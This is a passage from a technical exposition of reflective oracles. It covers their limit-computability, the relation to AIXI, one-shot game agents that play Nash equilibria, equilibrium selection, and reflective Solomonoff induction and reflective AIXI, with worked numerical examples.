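The program starts with one of the three possible tables for a single query, one for each of the values 0, 1/2 and 1. (The 2016 paper's count of two is an error that does not affect the proof.) It searches for an extension that passes the check, then for an extension of that one, and so on. If no extension of the current table passes, the program goes back one level and tries another table there.

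The program sometimes has to go back, as it does with the liar $L$. With a limit of two steps, $L$ has hardly started, so in the real search all five values pass at $k = 2$. Suppose the program picks 0. Later extensions can raise this value by 1/8, then 1/16, then 1/32, and so on, so it always stays below 1/4. Once the step limit is high enough for $L$ to finish, every table built from this choice fails, and the program has to return to $k = 2$ and pick another value.

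The search never runs out of tables because a reflective oracle exists. Rounding the oracle's answers more and more finely gives an infinite chain of tables, each of which passes the check and extends the one before. The program is explicit, but the proof that it can always continue relies on the non-constructive existence theorem of 2015.

The program also cannot go back to the same level forever, because each level has only finitely many tables and the program never needs to return to a table after ruling out all of its extensions. The choice at level 1 therefore becomes final after finitely many changes, and so does the choice at every later level. The final tables form an infinite chain. The value for each query converges along this chain because the permitted changes halve at every level.

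The limit is a reflective oracle. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability above $p$ when it uses the limit. As $k$ grows, the restrictions loosen and the margin shrinks, so the machine's probability of outputting 1 in the restricted run approaches the true probability from below. Eventually it stays above $p$, and the check then forces the table's value to be 1 at every later level. The argument for 0 is the same.

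Trying the tables in a different order can lead to a different reflective oracle. Two programs that are meant to approximate the same oracle therefore have to search in the same order.

### The 2025 version of the proof

Wyeth and colleagues withhold $2^{-k}$ from each answer, twice the original margin. The proof needs the larger margin because it assumes that a machine's output probabilities never fall from one table to its extension. With the original margin, they can fall. For example, at $k=2$ a value of 1/2 gives the answer 1 with probability $1/2 - 1/8 = 3/8$. An extension may lower the value to 3/8, and subtracting the new margin of 1/16 leaves a probability of only 5/16. With the doubled margin, the probability is 1/4 both before and after this change. In general, all the changes after level $k$ can add up to almost $2^{-k}$, and the margin has to be large enough to cover them.

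The larger margin makes the check more lenient. For the liar at $k = 2$, the values 1/4 and 3/4 now pass as well as 1/2. This is harmless because, once $L$ has time to finish, only values within $2^{-k}$ of 1/2 can pass at level $k$, and that range shrinks to 1/2 as $k$ grows.

The new proof also produces an oracle with a single cutoff for each machine and input, and works for any finite set of output symbols. Wyeth and colleagues achieve this by adding conditions to the check. As the threshold rises, the values in the table must not increase, and at most one may lie strictly between 0 and 1. Other conditions make the cutoffs add up to 1.

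Finally, they point out that a table can extend more than one other, so the tables do not form a tree, contrary to the 2016 paper. For example, at $k=2$, a value of 1/4 can come from either 0 or 1/2. This does not change how the search works.

### Why reflective oracles do not solve the halting problem

This theorem implies that no machine can solve the halting problem with every reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues prove this by contradiction. Suppose a machine $H$ could, so that with any reflective oracle it outputs 1 with probability above one half if a given program halts, and below one half if it does not. Then $H$ would also work with the limit-computable oracle $O$ that the search produces. Querying $O$ about $H$ with a threshold of 0.5 would give a definite and correct answer about any program.

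A machine with this ability could compute the values of $O$. It would run the search and, at each stage, determine whether the program will ever change its current choice, which is a question about halting. So one could build a machine $D$ that calculates, to within 1/3, the probability that $O$ answers 1 to the query $(D, 0.5)$. $D$ outputs 0 if the result is above one half, and 1 otherwise.

This calculation is deterministic, so $D$ always gives the same output. Because $O$ is reflective, its answer about $D$ must be a definite 0 or 1, and an accuracy of 1/3 is enough to tell which. But $D$ outputs the opposite, a contradiction. A similar contradiction rules out an oracle that reports exact probabilities.

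The same argument works for any limit-computable reflective oracle. The oracle described earlier, with the halting problem written into the cutoffs of a looping machine, does decide halting, so by this argument it cannot be limit-computable. Reflective oracles this strong therefore exist, but the search cannot find them.

A simpler version of the argument shows that no reflective oracle is even estimable. If one were, $D$ could calculate the oracle's answer about $D$ without using $H$.

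### Between estimable and limit-computable

Let $O$ be a limit-computable reflective oracle. Wyeth and colleagues show that machines with access to $O$ can produce every estimable probability measure. Every measure these machines can produce is also limit-computable, because a program can run the binary search for each cutoff using its current approximation of $O$.

The class includes more than the estimable measures. For example, a machine can output the oracle's answer to the $n$th query on the list as its $n$th bit. A program that could estimate the probabilities of this machine's outputs could also estimate $O$, which is impossible.

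This class is also smaller than the class of all limit-computable measures, by diagonalization. With a halting oracle, one can choose the $n$th bit of a string so that the $n$th machine in the list gives that bit a probability of at most 0.6. The resulting string is limit-computable, but none of the machines predicts it with certainty, so the measure that puts all its probability on this string is not in the class.

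### The comparison with AIXI

*On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) argues that a model of a perfect agent must be limit-computable to guide practical research. It proves that AIXI, as Hutter originally defined it for an infinite future, is not limit-computable.

One reason is that two actions can have exactly the same expected reward. Either is a good choice, but a program that has only fluctuating estimates of the rewards may switch between the actions forever, and it can never establish that the rewards are equal. The other reason is that Hutter's formula conditions on the environment producing percepts forever, and determining whether a program does this is even harder than determining whether it halts.

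Leike and Hutter fix both problems. They replace the formula with one that computes expected rewards one step at a time, without conditioning on the whole infinite future. They also let the agent be *ε-optimal*, meaning its expected reward may fall short of the best possible by up to a small amount ε. The agent then no longer needs to recognise exact ties. This version of AIXI is limit-computable, and Leike adds that ε may shrink toward zero over time at any computable rate.

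The negative result covers only the original formula and a particular choice of the universal machine that determines AIXI's weights. For the step-by-step formula, Leike and Hutter show that exactly optimal AIXI is at most one level above limit-computable, and their lower bound does not rule out that it is limit-computable. But Leike proves that AIXI is uncomputable for any choice of universal machine. If AIXI were computable, there would be a computable environment that gives no reward while the agent does what AIXI would do, and full reward forever once it does anything else. AIXI would learn to expect no reward from its own policy and would eventually deviate from it, which is a contradiction.

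*Reflective AIXI* is an agent of the same kind whose hypotheses are all the environments that machines with a shared reflective oracle can produce. It uses the oracle to compare two actions, and the oracle always gives an answer. If the actions tie, the answer may be random, but either action is optimal. Completion ensures that every environment keeps producing percepts, so the second problem does not arise. Leike and colleagues show that a machine with the oracle can therefore follow an exactly optimal policy rather than an ε-optimal one. If the oracle is limit-computable, so are the probabilities of the agent's actions.

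However, reflective AIXI is a different agent from AIXI, not a way of computing it. Its class of hypotheses includes measures that are not lower semicomputable, which AIXI's class excludes. AIXI's class includes semimeasures with missing probability, while the reflective class contains only their completed versions. Unlike reflective AIXI, AIXI is missing from its own class, even if it is allowed a small loss. Meulemans and colleagues note that ε-optimal AIXI is limit-computable but not lower semicomputable.

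Limit-computability is also far from a practical algorithm. At $k = 20$ the machines run for only 20 steps, and there are already about $10^{120}$ tables. At any moment the program may be exploring a branch that it will later abandon, and its current answers can then be completely wrong. A better program could be faster, but it could not report when its answers had reached a given accuracy, because no reflective oracle is estimable.

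## One-shot games: choosing an action with one oracle call

An agent making a single decision can find its best action by asking a reflective oracle one question. Fallenstein and colleagues designed such an agent in 2015 and showed that when several of them share a world, they play a Nash equilibrium.

### The agent and its world

The agent has two actions, 0 and 1. Its program $A$ is part of a larger program $W$, the *world program*, which simulates the whole environment and returns the outcome. In the simplest example, $W$ runs $A$ and returns 20 dollars if the agent plays 0 and 15 dollars if it plays 1. If the agent is unsure which world it is in, $W$ first draws one of the agent's hypotheses at random, according to the agent's beliefs, and then runs it.

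To choose well, the agent needs a second program, $W_A(a)$, which returns the outcome that would follow from action $a$, whether or not the agent takes it. In the example, $W_A(0)$ returns 20 dollars and $W_A(1)$ returns 15. For the action the agent does take, $W_A$ must return the same outcome as $W$, so $W = W_A(A)$. For a robot, $W_A(a)$ might simulate the robot's surroundings with $a$ in place of the signal from its decision-making component. The construction takes $W_A$ as given. An agent that rates actions by what they would cause follows *causal decision theory*.

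A utility function $u$ assigns every outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the agent should take the action with the higher expected utility. In the dollar example, it can estimate the expected utilities by running $W_A(0)$ and $W_A(1)$ many times and averaging the utilities of the outcomes. But if the world contains another agent that does the same, each simulates the other forever.

### The machine E

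The agent instead relies on a machine $E$. This machine runs $W_A(1)$ and $W_A(0)$ once each, then outputs 1 with probability

$$\frac{u(W_A(1)) - u(W_A(0)) + 1}{2}$$

and 0 otherwise. The difference in utility lies between −1 and 1, so the formula always gives a valid probability. On average over everything random in the world, $E$ outputs 1 with probability above one half exactly when action 1 has the higher expected utility, and below one half when action 0 does. The agent queries the oracle on $(E, 1/2)$ and plays the answer.

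Suppose 20 dollars has utility 1 and 15 dollars has utility 0.75. Then $E$ outputs 1 with probability $(0.75 - 1 + 1)/2 = 0.375$. A reflective oracle must answer 0, and the agent takes the 20 dollars.

The agent avoids the infinite loop because it never runs $E$. Even if something else runs $E$, and $E$ contains other agents of this kind, each of them makes one oracle call and stops.

If the two actions are equally good, $E$ outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle may give either answer with any probability. Either answer leads to an optimal action. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that the agent maximizes expected utility if and only if the oracle is reflective on this one query.

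Wyeth and colleagues point out that a more obvious design fails to deal with ties if it uses the oracle to estimate both utilities and takes the action with the larger one. They note that the same difficulty arises in approximating AIXI. Ties are common in games because a player who strictly prefers heads never plays tails, so anyone who randomizes in an equilibrium must be exactly indifferent.

With more than two actions, the agent compares action 0 with action 1, then compares the winner with action 2, and so on. This takes one query fewer than the number of actions.

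### Several agents in one world

The world program can also run $n$ of these agents and compute an outcome from all their actions. Fixing agent $i$'s action at $a$ and running the other agents as usual gives the outcome that would follow if agent $i$ played $a$. Each agent has its own utility function $u_i$ and its own machine $E_i$, and plays the oracle's answer to $(E_i, 1/2)$. The programs refer to one another in a circle, which Kleene's theorem permits. For example, $E_1$ runs agent 2, whose program contains the code of $E_2$, and $E_2$ runs agent 1.

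Agent 2 is a subroutine of the world program, so agent 1 does not need to know that agent 2 is a player. If a biased coin replaced agent 2, agent 1 would use the same method and play a best response to the coin.

Let $s_i$ be the probability that agent $i$ plays 1. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that these probabilities form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective on the $n$ queries $(E_i, 1/2)$.

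The proof compares two definitions. Because agent $i$ plays the oracle's answer, $s_i$ is also the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the query about $E_i$. Calls to the oracle are independent, so when $E_i$ runs the other agents, they play 1 with the same probabilities as in the actual game. $E_i$ therefore outputs 1 with probability above one half exactly when action 1 is the better reply to their strategies. There are three cases:

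- If action 1 is strictly better, $s_i$ must be 1.
- If action 0 is strictly better, $s_i$ must be 0.
- If they are equally good, $s_i$ can be anything.

A Nash equilibrium requires every player to play a best response, so no player gives positive probability to an inferior action. The definition of a reflective oracle imposes the same condition at a threshold of one half.

The theorem would fail if repeated queries always returned the same answer. In matching pennies, the mismatcher could then make the matcher's query, see what the matcher was about to play, and play the opposite. Because the calls are independent, the mismatcher can learn only the probabilities of the matcher's actions from that query.

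Every reflective oracle therefore makes the agents play some equilibrium. Conversely, for any equilibrium of a game with rational payoffs, there is a reflective oracle that makes them play it. One fixes the oracle's answers to the $n$ queries at the equilibrium probabilities, then extends the oracle to all other queries. The correspondence is many-to-one, because oracles that agree on these $n$ queries can differ on queries unrelated to the game. Taylor, writing online as jessicata (2015), in *Forum Digest*, incorrectly called it one-to-one.

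### An asymmetric matching pennies

In ordinary matching pennies both players use a fair coin, which one might have guessed from the symmetry. Suppose instead that player 1 earns twice as much for matching on action 1 as for matching on action 0. The payoffs, with player 1's first, are:

| | Player 2 plays 0 | Player 2 plays 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 plays 0 | 1/2, 0 | 0, 1 |
| Player 1 plays 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |

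Player 1 expects $s_2$ from action 1 and $(1-s_2)/2$ from action 0. Player 2 expects $1-s_1$ from action 1 and $s_1$ from action 0. Putting these into the formula for $E$ gives

$$P(E_1 = 1) = \frac{3s_2 + 1}{4}, \qquad P(E_2 = 1) = 1 - s_1$$

The first probability equals one half when $s_2 = 1/3$. If $s_2$ were larger, the oracle would have to answer 1 to player 1's query, so $s_1$ would be 1. Then $E_2$ would never output 1, the oracle would always answer 0 to player 2, and $s_2$ would be 0, a contradiction. If $s_2$ were smaller than 1/3, then $s_1$ would be 0 and $s_2$ would be 1, again a contradiction. So $s_2 = 1/3$. Since this is neither 0 nor 1, player 2 must be indifferent, which requires $s_1 = 1/2$.

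Every reflective oracle must therefore make player 1 play action 1 half the time and player 2 play it a third of the time. As with the liar, the oracle can't choose its probabilities freely at the threshold, because each player's odds have to keep the other player indifferent. Doubling player 1's prize for matching on action 1 makes player 2 play that action less often but doesn't change how often player 1 plays it. All the randomness in the agents' choices comes from the oracle, and neither agent's program flips a coin or calculates an equilibrium.

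Fallenstein and colleagues compare this with *self-ratification*, a condition that James Joyce and Allan Gibbard discuss in connection with causal decision theory. An action is self-ratifying if the agent still judges it best after treating its own choice as evidence. In ordinary matching pennies against an accurate predictor, flipping a fair coin is self-ratifying for the matcher, but playing heads is not, because choosing heads is evidence that the opponent predicted it and is playing tails.

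### From queries back to games

Fallenstein and colleagues also do the reverse and turn queries into a game. They start with a finite set of $n$ queries $(M_i, p_i)$, where the machines may query the oracle only about members of this set and each makes at most $B$ calls. In any equilibrium of the resulting game, the players' strategies give the answers of an oracle that is reflective on the set.

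Each query has a *main player*, whose probability of playing 1 is the oracle's probability of answering 1. The payoff for playing 0 is the threshold $p_i$. The expected payoff for playing 1 should be the probability that $M_i$ outputs 1. The main player then prefers 1 when this probability is above the threshold and 0 when it is below, as the definition of a reflective oracle requires.

The difficulty is that $M_i$ may query the oracle about itself. For example, the liar machine from earlier outputs 1 with probability $1-s$, where $s$ is the main player's probability of playing 1. But a payoff can depend only on the actions in a single round, and when the main player plays 1, that action doesn't show how often it plays 0. The game therefore includes *copy players*, who play 1 with the same probability as the main player but independently of it. Each main player has $B$ copies, because a machine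 that makes several calls needs a separate answer for each.

Each copy has an *auxiliary player*, whose role is to make the copy play 1 with the same probability as the main player. The copy earns 1 whenever it plays the same action as its auxiliary player. The auxiliary player earns 1 by playing 0 when the main player plays 0 and the copy plays 1, or by playing 1 when the main player plays 1 and the copy plays 0. If the main player plays 1 with probability $s$ and the copy plays 1 with probability $c$, the auxiliary player expects $c(1-s)$ from playing 0 and $s(1-c)$ from playing 1, a difference of $c - s$.

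If $c > s$, the auxiliary player always plays 0, so the copy also does best by always playing 0. Then $c = 0$, which contradicts the assumption. If $c < s$, both always play 1, so $c = 1$, which is also a contradiction. So $c = s$ at equilibrium.

The game has $n$ main players, $nB$ copies and $nB$ auxiliary players, or $n(2B+1)$ in total. The liar makes one call about one query, so its game has three players. The main player gets 0.5 for playing 0. If it plays 1, it gets 1 when the copy plays 0 and nothing otherwise, which averages $1-s$. The only equilibrium is $s = 0.5$. The earlier machine that queries the oracle twice about itself needs five players. The asymmetric pennies game becomes a ten-player game, because it has two queries and each $E_i$ runs the other agent twice.

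Nash's theorem guarantees that these games have equilibria, which gives a simpler existence proof for finite sets of this kind. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria will also find the oracle's answers on these sets. The general fixed-point proof is still necessary for the set of all queries, which is infinite.

### Is this a foundation for game theory?

Fallenstein and colleagues present their result as a foundation for classical game theory in which players are not special, and it does remove players' special status. *Embedded Agency* agrees that the framework lets one reason about agents in the same way as other parts of the environment, but lists as a major limitation the assumption that agents know every consequence of their beliefs.

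One might also expect a foundation to explain why rational players end up in an equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger (1995), in *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium*, asked what players must know for this to happen. Their simplest answer is that if every player is rational, knows their own payoffs and knows the others' strategies, the strategies form an equilibrium. This follows almost directly from the definition. More conditions are needed when players have only conjectures about one another, since in a game with three or more players, for example, two of them might disagree about what a third will do.

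Agents with a reflective oracle meet the simple condition because the oracle's answers reflect the true odds of everyone's play. They also cannot disagree about a third player, since they all consult the same oracle. The new result is that programs can have this knowledge of one another without contradiction. How they might acquire it is a separate question. Wyeth and colleagues see no convincing reason to play an equilibrium strategy when strategies are private. For example, a player whose opponent has usually chosen rock in rock-paper-scissors might sensibly choose paper.

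The gap is easiest to see in a game with several equilibria. Suppose two drivers approach each other and each plays 0 or 1 to choose a side of the road. Each gets a payoff of 1 if their choices match and 0 if they crash. Then $P(E_1 = 1) = s_2$ and $P(E_2 = 1) = s_1$. A reflective oracle can make both drivers always play 0, make both always play 1, or make each flip a fair coin, so that they crash half the time. The earlier machine that outputs the oracle's answer about itself has the same three possibilities. *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* likens them to multiple equilibria in games.

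The drivers agree on a side because they share an oracle whose answers already determine which side it is. Their programs and payoffs don't select one of these outcomes. If one driver used an oracle of the first kind and the other an oracle of the second, each would confidently expect the other to cooperate and they would crash every time. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical and find it hard to justify for players in general. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might suit members of a common culture or the parts of a single mind.

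*mirix stanford report* describes a May 2015 workshop, attended by Taylor, where participants adapted *trembling-hand perfection* from game theory to try to narrow down the choice of oracle. The method is to add a little noise to the oracle's answers, find a reflective oracle for the noisy programs, and let the noise shrink to zero. Take a game in which both players get 1 if both play 1, and nothing otherwise. Without noise, both can be stuck playing 0, because neither gains by switching alone. With any noise, the other player sometimes plays 1, so playing 1 is strictly better.

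In a stag hunt, a little noise does not rule out an oracle that makes both players hunt hare, even though both would do better hunting stag. Hunting stag pays 1 if the other player joins in and 0 otherwise, while hunting hare always pays 0.75, so hunting stag is worthwhile only if the other player does so more than three quarters of the time. *Reflective oracles and superationality* considers a different agent, which shifts some probability toward another action whenever small shifts by both players would benefit both. This agent can also get stuck on hare, since small shifts toward stag make both players worse off.

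*cooperative oracles introduction*, which presents joint work with Sam Eisenstat, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nisan Stiennon, proposes choosing a reflective oracle that is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other reflective oracle would make some machine better off without making another worse off. Applied to all machines at once, this condition would rule out nothing, because for every machine there is another with the opposite utility function. The proposal therefore counts only the machines that a computation depends on through its queries. In the stag hunt, such an oracle would make both players choose stag. On the road, it would rule out the coin flips but could not choose between the two sides. It would not change the outcome of a game with only one equilibrium, such as the prisoner's dilemma. The proposal also builds the selection of an equilibrium into the oracle, so the players' own reasoning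 still does not explain it.

The result that agents play a Nash equilibrium depends on the oracle randomizing its answers independently. *A correlated analogue of reflective oracles* instead uses a single random draw to fix the answers to all queries. Each answer must be correct given what it reveals about the rest of the draw. Agents using these answers play a *correlated equilibrium*, in which a shared random signal can coordinate their actions, as a traffic light does. The two drivers could then both play 0 half the time and both play 1 the other half without ever crashing. This is impossible in a Nash equilibrium because the players randomize independently.

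## Reflective Solomonoff induction and reflective AIXI

Unlike the agents in one-shot games, which act once on fixed beliefs, AIXI has to learn about its world from a long history, so it needs a predictor. Fallenstein and colleagues built a version of Solomonoff induction out of machines with access to a reflective oracle, and a version of AIXI on top of it. Both are also machines with access to that oracle, so each can appear inside its own hypotheses.

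A hypothesis about a sequence has to account for infinitely many bits, but a reflective oracle answers questions about a single output bit. An early version of the theory therefore used an oracle that answers questions about whole strings. *Multibit reflective oracles* notes that this oracle is no more powerful than the single-bit one, though it takes several tricks to construct one from the other. *Single-bit reflective oracles are enough* gives the simpler solution that has been used since, in which each hypothesis reads the bits so far and outputs only the next one.

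### Prediction by rejection sampling

In their 2015 slides, Fallenstein and colleagues describe the predictor as an algorithm. Call it $R$. Given a string $x$, it does the following:

1. Draw a machine $M$ at random, with higher probability for shorter programs.
2. Replace $M$ with its completion $N$, the version that never gets stuck.
3. Accept $N$ with probability $N(x)$, the probability that $N$ would have produced $x$. Otherwise, return to step 1.
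4. Run $N$ on $x$ and output the resulting bit.

This is *rejection sampling*. One way to do step 3 is to run $N$ on the empty string and check that it outputs the first bit of $x$, then run it on that bit and check for the second, and so on. $N$ passes every check with probability exactly $N(x)$.

Suppose there are three machines. The first always outputs 1 and has weight 1/4, the second always outputs 0 and has weight 1/4, and the third flips a fair coin and has weight 1/2. The data are 111. In each round, $R$ draws and accepts the first machine with probability 1/4 and the third with probability 1/2 × 1/8 = 1/16, and it never accepts the second. The accepted machine is the first with probability 0.8, so $R$ outputs 1 with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9, the same probability that Bayes's rule gives.

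Acceptance takes 3.2 rounds on average in this example, and far more for long strings. But $R$ halts with probability 1, because the coin-flipping machine always has some chance of acceptance. The oracle's cutoff for $R$ is therefore exactly $R$'s forecast, so any other machine can find that forecast by binary search without running $R$.

### An environment that contradicts the predictor

$R$'s probability for a string is a weighted average over the completed machines. So if a machine has weight $w$ and gives a string $x$ probability $\mu(x)$, then $R$ gives $x$ probability at least $w\,\mu(x)$. This property, called *dominance*, is sufficient for Solomonoff's convergence theorem. If the data come from $\mu$, the expected total squared error of $R$'s forecasts is at most $\tfrac12 \ln(1/w)$. For a weight of $2^{-\ell}$ this is about $0.35\,\ell$, as in the original theorem, but now the source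 can be any machine with the oracle.

One of these sources, a machine $D$, is designed to defeat $R$. After each string $x$, $D$ queries the oracle on whether $R$ outputs 1 with probability above one half, then outputs the opposite of the answer, so it always emits the bit to which $R$ assigns a lower probability. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that one could do the same to a predictor in the real world.

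Let $r$ be $R$'s forecast for a 1 and let $d$ be the probability that $D$ outputs 1. If $r$ is above one half, $D$ always outputs 0, so $d = 0$. If $r$ is below one half, $d = 1$. In both cases the forecast is wrong by more than one half. Since the errors must shrink toward zero, $r$ must eventually be exactly one half. At that value the oracle can randomize, so $d$ can also be close to one half.

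While $R$ is still learning, its forecast can differ from one half. Suppose $R$ gives $D$ a weight of 0.1, and its other hypotheses give a 1 an average probability of 0.9. Then $r$ is at least 0.81, so $D$ is certain to output 0 and $r$ is exactly 0.81. $R$ had given this 0 a probability of 0.19, so by Bayes's rule the weight of $D$ rises to 0.1/0.19, or about 0.53.

Once $D$ has more than half the weight, the only consistent forecast is one half. If $r$ were above one half, $D$ would output 0, and the other hypotheses would not have enough weight to keep $r$ there. A forecast below one half fails in the same way. If the other hypotheses still give a 1 probability 0.9, the oracle has to make $D$ output 1 about 14% of the time to bring the weighted average to exactly 0.5. As the weight of $D$ approaches 1, its output approaches a fair coin flip.

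Whenever the forecast differs from one half, the weight of $D$ more than doubles, as it did in the example. When the forecast is one half, the weight can rise or fall, but its logarithm does not fall on average. So if $D$ starts with a weight of $2^{-100}$, $R$ makes on average at most 100 forecasts that differ from one half over an infinite sequence.

$R$ never gives the next bit a probability above one half in this environment. The same is true of a computable predictor facing a program that does the opposite of what the predictor forecasts. That program is deterministic, so the true probability of its next bit is always 1, and the predictor's errors never shrink. $D$, however, becomes random, so one half becomes the correct forecast.

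### The class of environments and its mixture

An agent's environment also responds to actions. In the reflective version, an environment is a machine that reads the whole history, including the latest action, and outputs the next percept. If percepts are strings of bits, the machine outputs one bit at a time, also reading the bits of the percept so far. The mixture does not predict actions, because they are only inputs, whereas the later agents of Meulemans and colleagues also predict their own actions.

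Leike and colleagues define the class of *reflective environments* by listing all machines with access to a fixed reflective oracle $O$ and completing each one:

$$\mathcal M^O_{\text{refl}} = \{\nu_1, \nu_2, \nu_3, \dots\}$$

Here $\nu_i$ is the completion of the $i$th machine. Completion ensures that every machine on the list gives a proper environment, so we don't need to remove the ones that get stuck.

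Each environment $\nu$ gets a positive weight $w(\nu)$, and the weights add up to at most 1. A common choice is $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program that prints a description of the machine for $\nu$. These weights add up to less than 1, and an algorithm can approximate them only from below, because it may always find a shorter program later.

Wyeth and colleagues note that the 2015 proof by rejection sampling does not extend to such weights. If the weights add up to 0.9, a machine that draws hypotheses with these probabilities gets stuck in a tenth of its draws. If the mixture also assigns the data so far a probability of 1/1000, the machine usually gets stuck before it accepts a hypothesis, so it produces a forecast only about 1% of the time. The oracle could then assign the other 99% of the probability arbitrarily.

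The solution is to build the posterior weights into a machine $Q$ that contains its own description. Write $h_{<t}$ for the history before cycle $t$, and $\bar\xi$ for the completion of $Q$. The posterior weight of an environment is

$$w(\nu \mid h_{<t}) \;=\; w(\nu)\,\frac{\nu(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}{\bar\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})}$$

and $Q$ outputs the next percept $e_t$ with probability

$$\xi(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) \;=\; \sum_{\nu} w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\;\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$$

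Leike and colleagues outlined this construction in 2016. Wyeth and colleagues gave the full algorithm for a mixture over policies in 2025, and the same method works for environments.

$Q$ can sample a percept by approximating the probability of each one from below. It draws a random number between 0 and 1, and gives each percept more of that interval as the estimate of its probability rises. It outputs the percept whose share contains the random number, or runs forever if none ever does.

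This method needs probabilities whose estimates only rise. An ordinary Bayesian forecast, like Solomonoff's, divides one rising estimate by another, so the result can rise or fall. $Q$ instead divides by the completed probability, which it can find to any accuracy by binary search.

For example, take two hypotheses about a string: one always outputs 1 and has weight 0.5, and the other is a fair coin with weight 0.4. $Q$ outputs 1 as the first bit with probability 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 and 0 with probability 0.2, and gets stuck otherwise. Suppose the oracle's completion raises the probability of a first 1 from 0.7 to 0.75. After a first 1, $Q$ outputs another 1 with probability (0.5 + 0.1)/0.75 = 0.8. So the completed mixture gives the string 11 a probability of at least 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6, which equals the weighted sum of the two hypotheses' probabilities for it, 0.5 + 0.1.

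The two factors of 0.75 cancel, and the same happens for every history. Completion can only increase the probability of a percept, so

$$\bar\xi(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) \;\ge\; \bar\xi(e_{<t}\,\|\,a_{<t})\,\sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h_{<t})\,\nu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) \;=\; \sum_\nu w(\nu)\,\nu(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t})$$

The completed mixture therefore dominates every environment in the class. It also belongs to the class, because it is the completion of a machine on the list.

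$Q$ can use its own completed forecasts without circularity, because predicting the percept in cycle $t$ requires only the forecasts for earlier cycles, and the first forecast requires none. A hypothesis in the mixture can still query the oracle about $Q$'s forecast for the current cycle, as $D$ did with $R$. Such a query creates a loop that never reaches a shorter history, and the loop has a consistent solution only because the oracle is reflective.

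### Hypotheses that copy the predictor

The class contains the mixture, so it also contains any hypothesis that a machine can build from the mixture's forecasts. Kusum uses this to show that the reflective predictor can learn a pattern in part of a sequence even if no machine could have produced the rest.

Suppose that every even bit repeats the bit before it, while the odd bits are arbitrary. The convergence theorem does not apply, because the source of the whole sequence may not be in the class. Kusum cites a 2011 result by Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane that ordinary Solomonoff induction can fail to learn even this pattern, though a version with normalized probabilities does learn it. They used the predictor's forecasts to choose odd bits so that the probability it gives the correct bit stays below 1 by a fixed margin at infinitely many even positions.

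The reflective predictor always learns the pattern. Consider a hypothesis that copies the predictor's forecasts for the odd bits and predicts each even bit with certainty. This hypothesis belongs to the class, so dominance applies. If its description takes 50 bits, the predictor gives every string at least $2^{-50}$ times the probability that the hypothesis gives, up to a constant factor. The two agree on the odd bits, so only the even bits can change the ratio of the predictor's probability to the hypothesis's. Each time the predictor gives the correct even bit a probability of one half or less, that ratio shrinks by a factor of at least 2. Apart from the constant, this can happen at most 50 times, and the same bound forces the predictor's probability for the correct even bit to converge to 1.

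This argument does not work for ordinary Solomonoff induction. Its forecasts are only limit-computable, and a hypothesis that copies them may be outside its class.

Kusum extends the result to rules that give a range of probabilities, such as a rule that the bit after two zeros is a 1 with probability between 0.6 and 0.7. If the source obeys the rule, the predictor's forecasts approach the permitted range with probability 1.

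The predictor is also *calibrated* on every sequence, whatever its source. If its forecasts keep falling between 0.25 and 0.35, for example, the proportion of ones at those times approaches that range. Suppose instead that the proportion stayed at 0.45. Then a hypothesis that copied the predictor but slightly raised its forecasts in this range would outperform it by an ever-growing factor, contradicting dominance. (The exact statement gives less weight to forecasts near the ends of the range, because a machine cannot always tell whether a forecast is exactly at an endpoint.)

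Kusum also considers the reverse question, whether one can recover every hypothesis in the class from the predictor's forecasts alone. This is possible for a modified predictor, whose forecasts after the strings 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on encode the probabilities that the other hypotheses assign. No sequence begins with more than one of these strings, so the change affects at most one forecast along any sequence. The change lowers the predictor's probability for any string by at most a factor of 3, so dominance still holds. Kusum leaves open whether one can also recover the hypotheses from the original predictor.

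### Choosing actions

An agent also has to plan. The *value* of an action is the expected discounted sum of future rewards if the agent takes it and then acts optimally. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, and Leike and colleagues scale the sum so that values do too.

With the oracle, a machine can estimate the value of an action to any accuracy by planning enough cycles ahead, averaging over the possible percepts and choosing the best action at each step. If each cycle counts half as much as the one before, the cycles after the tenth carry less than a thousandth of the total weight, so ignoring them changes the value by less than a thousandth.

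Estimates cannot settle exact ties, so the agent compares two actions with a single oracle query, as the one-shot agents did. The machine $E$ in the query now uses the values of the two actions in place of the utilities. $E$ can only estimate these values, so it draws a random number between 0 and 1 and refines its estimate of the probability with which it should output 1 until it is clear whether the random number is above or below that probability. The two are equal with probability 0, so $E$ halts with probability 1.

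Every environment in the class has an optimal policy that a machine with the oracle can follow. Fallenstein and colleagues stated this result without proof in 2015, and Leike and colleagues proved it in 2016.

The oracle may answer randomly at a tie, so the resulting policy may be random too, even though every environment also has a deterministic optimal policy. A rule such as "play the first action if the values are equal" would make the policy deterministic, but a machine would have to detect the tie to follow it. Leike and colleagues note that the deterministic optimal policies are typically not computable with the oracle.

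Randomness can be unavoidable when the environment contains a predictor of the agent. Suppose an agent repeatedly plays matching pennies as the matcher, and its opponent queries the oracle about the agent's policy and plays the side the agent is less likely to play. As in the one-shot game, both must then play heads with probability one half. Always playing heads would earn the agent just as much against an opponent that plays heads half the time, but if the agent had that policy, this opponent would always play tails.

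### Environments that contain reflective AIXI

Reflective AIXI follows an optimal policy for the completed mixture. The mixture is in the class, so a machine with the oracle can follow this policy. An environment can therefore run reflective AIXI as a subroutine and still belong to the class.

When two reflective AIXIs play matching pennies repeatedly and each sees only whether it has won, the first agent's environment is a machine that works out from the first agent's history what the second agent has done and seen. The machine then runs the second agent's policy, compares the two coins and reports a win or a loss. Its program consists of the rules of the game and a description of reflective AIXI, so it has a finite length, and the first agent gives it a positive prior weight. The second agent has a matching hypothesis about the first, whereas ordinary AIXI has no such hypothesis about another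 AIXI.

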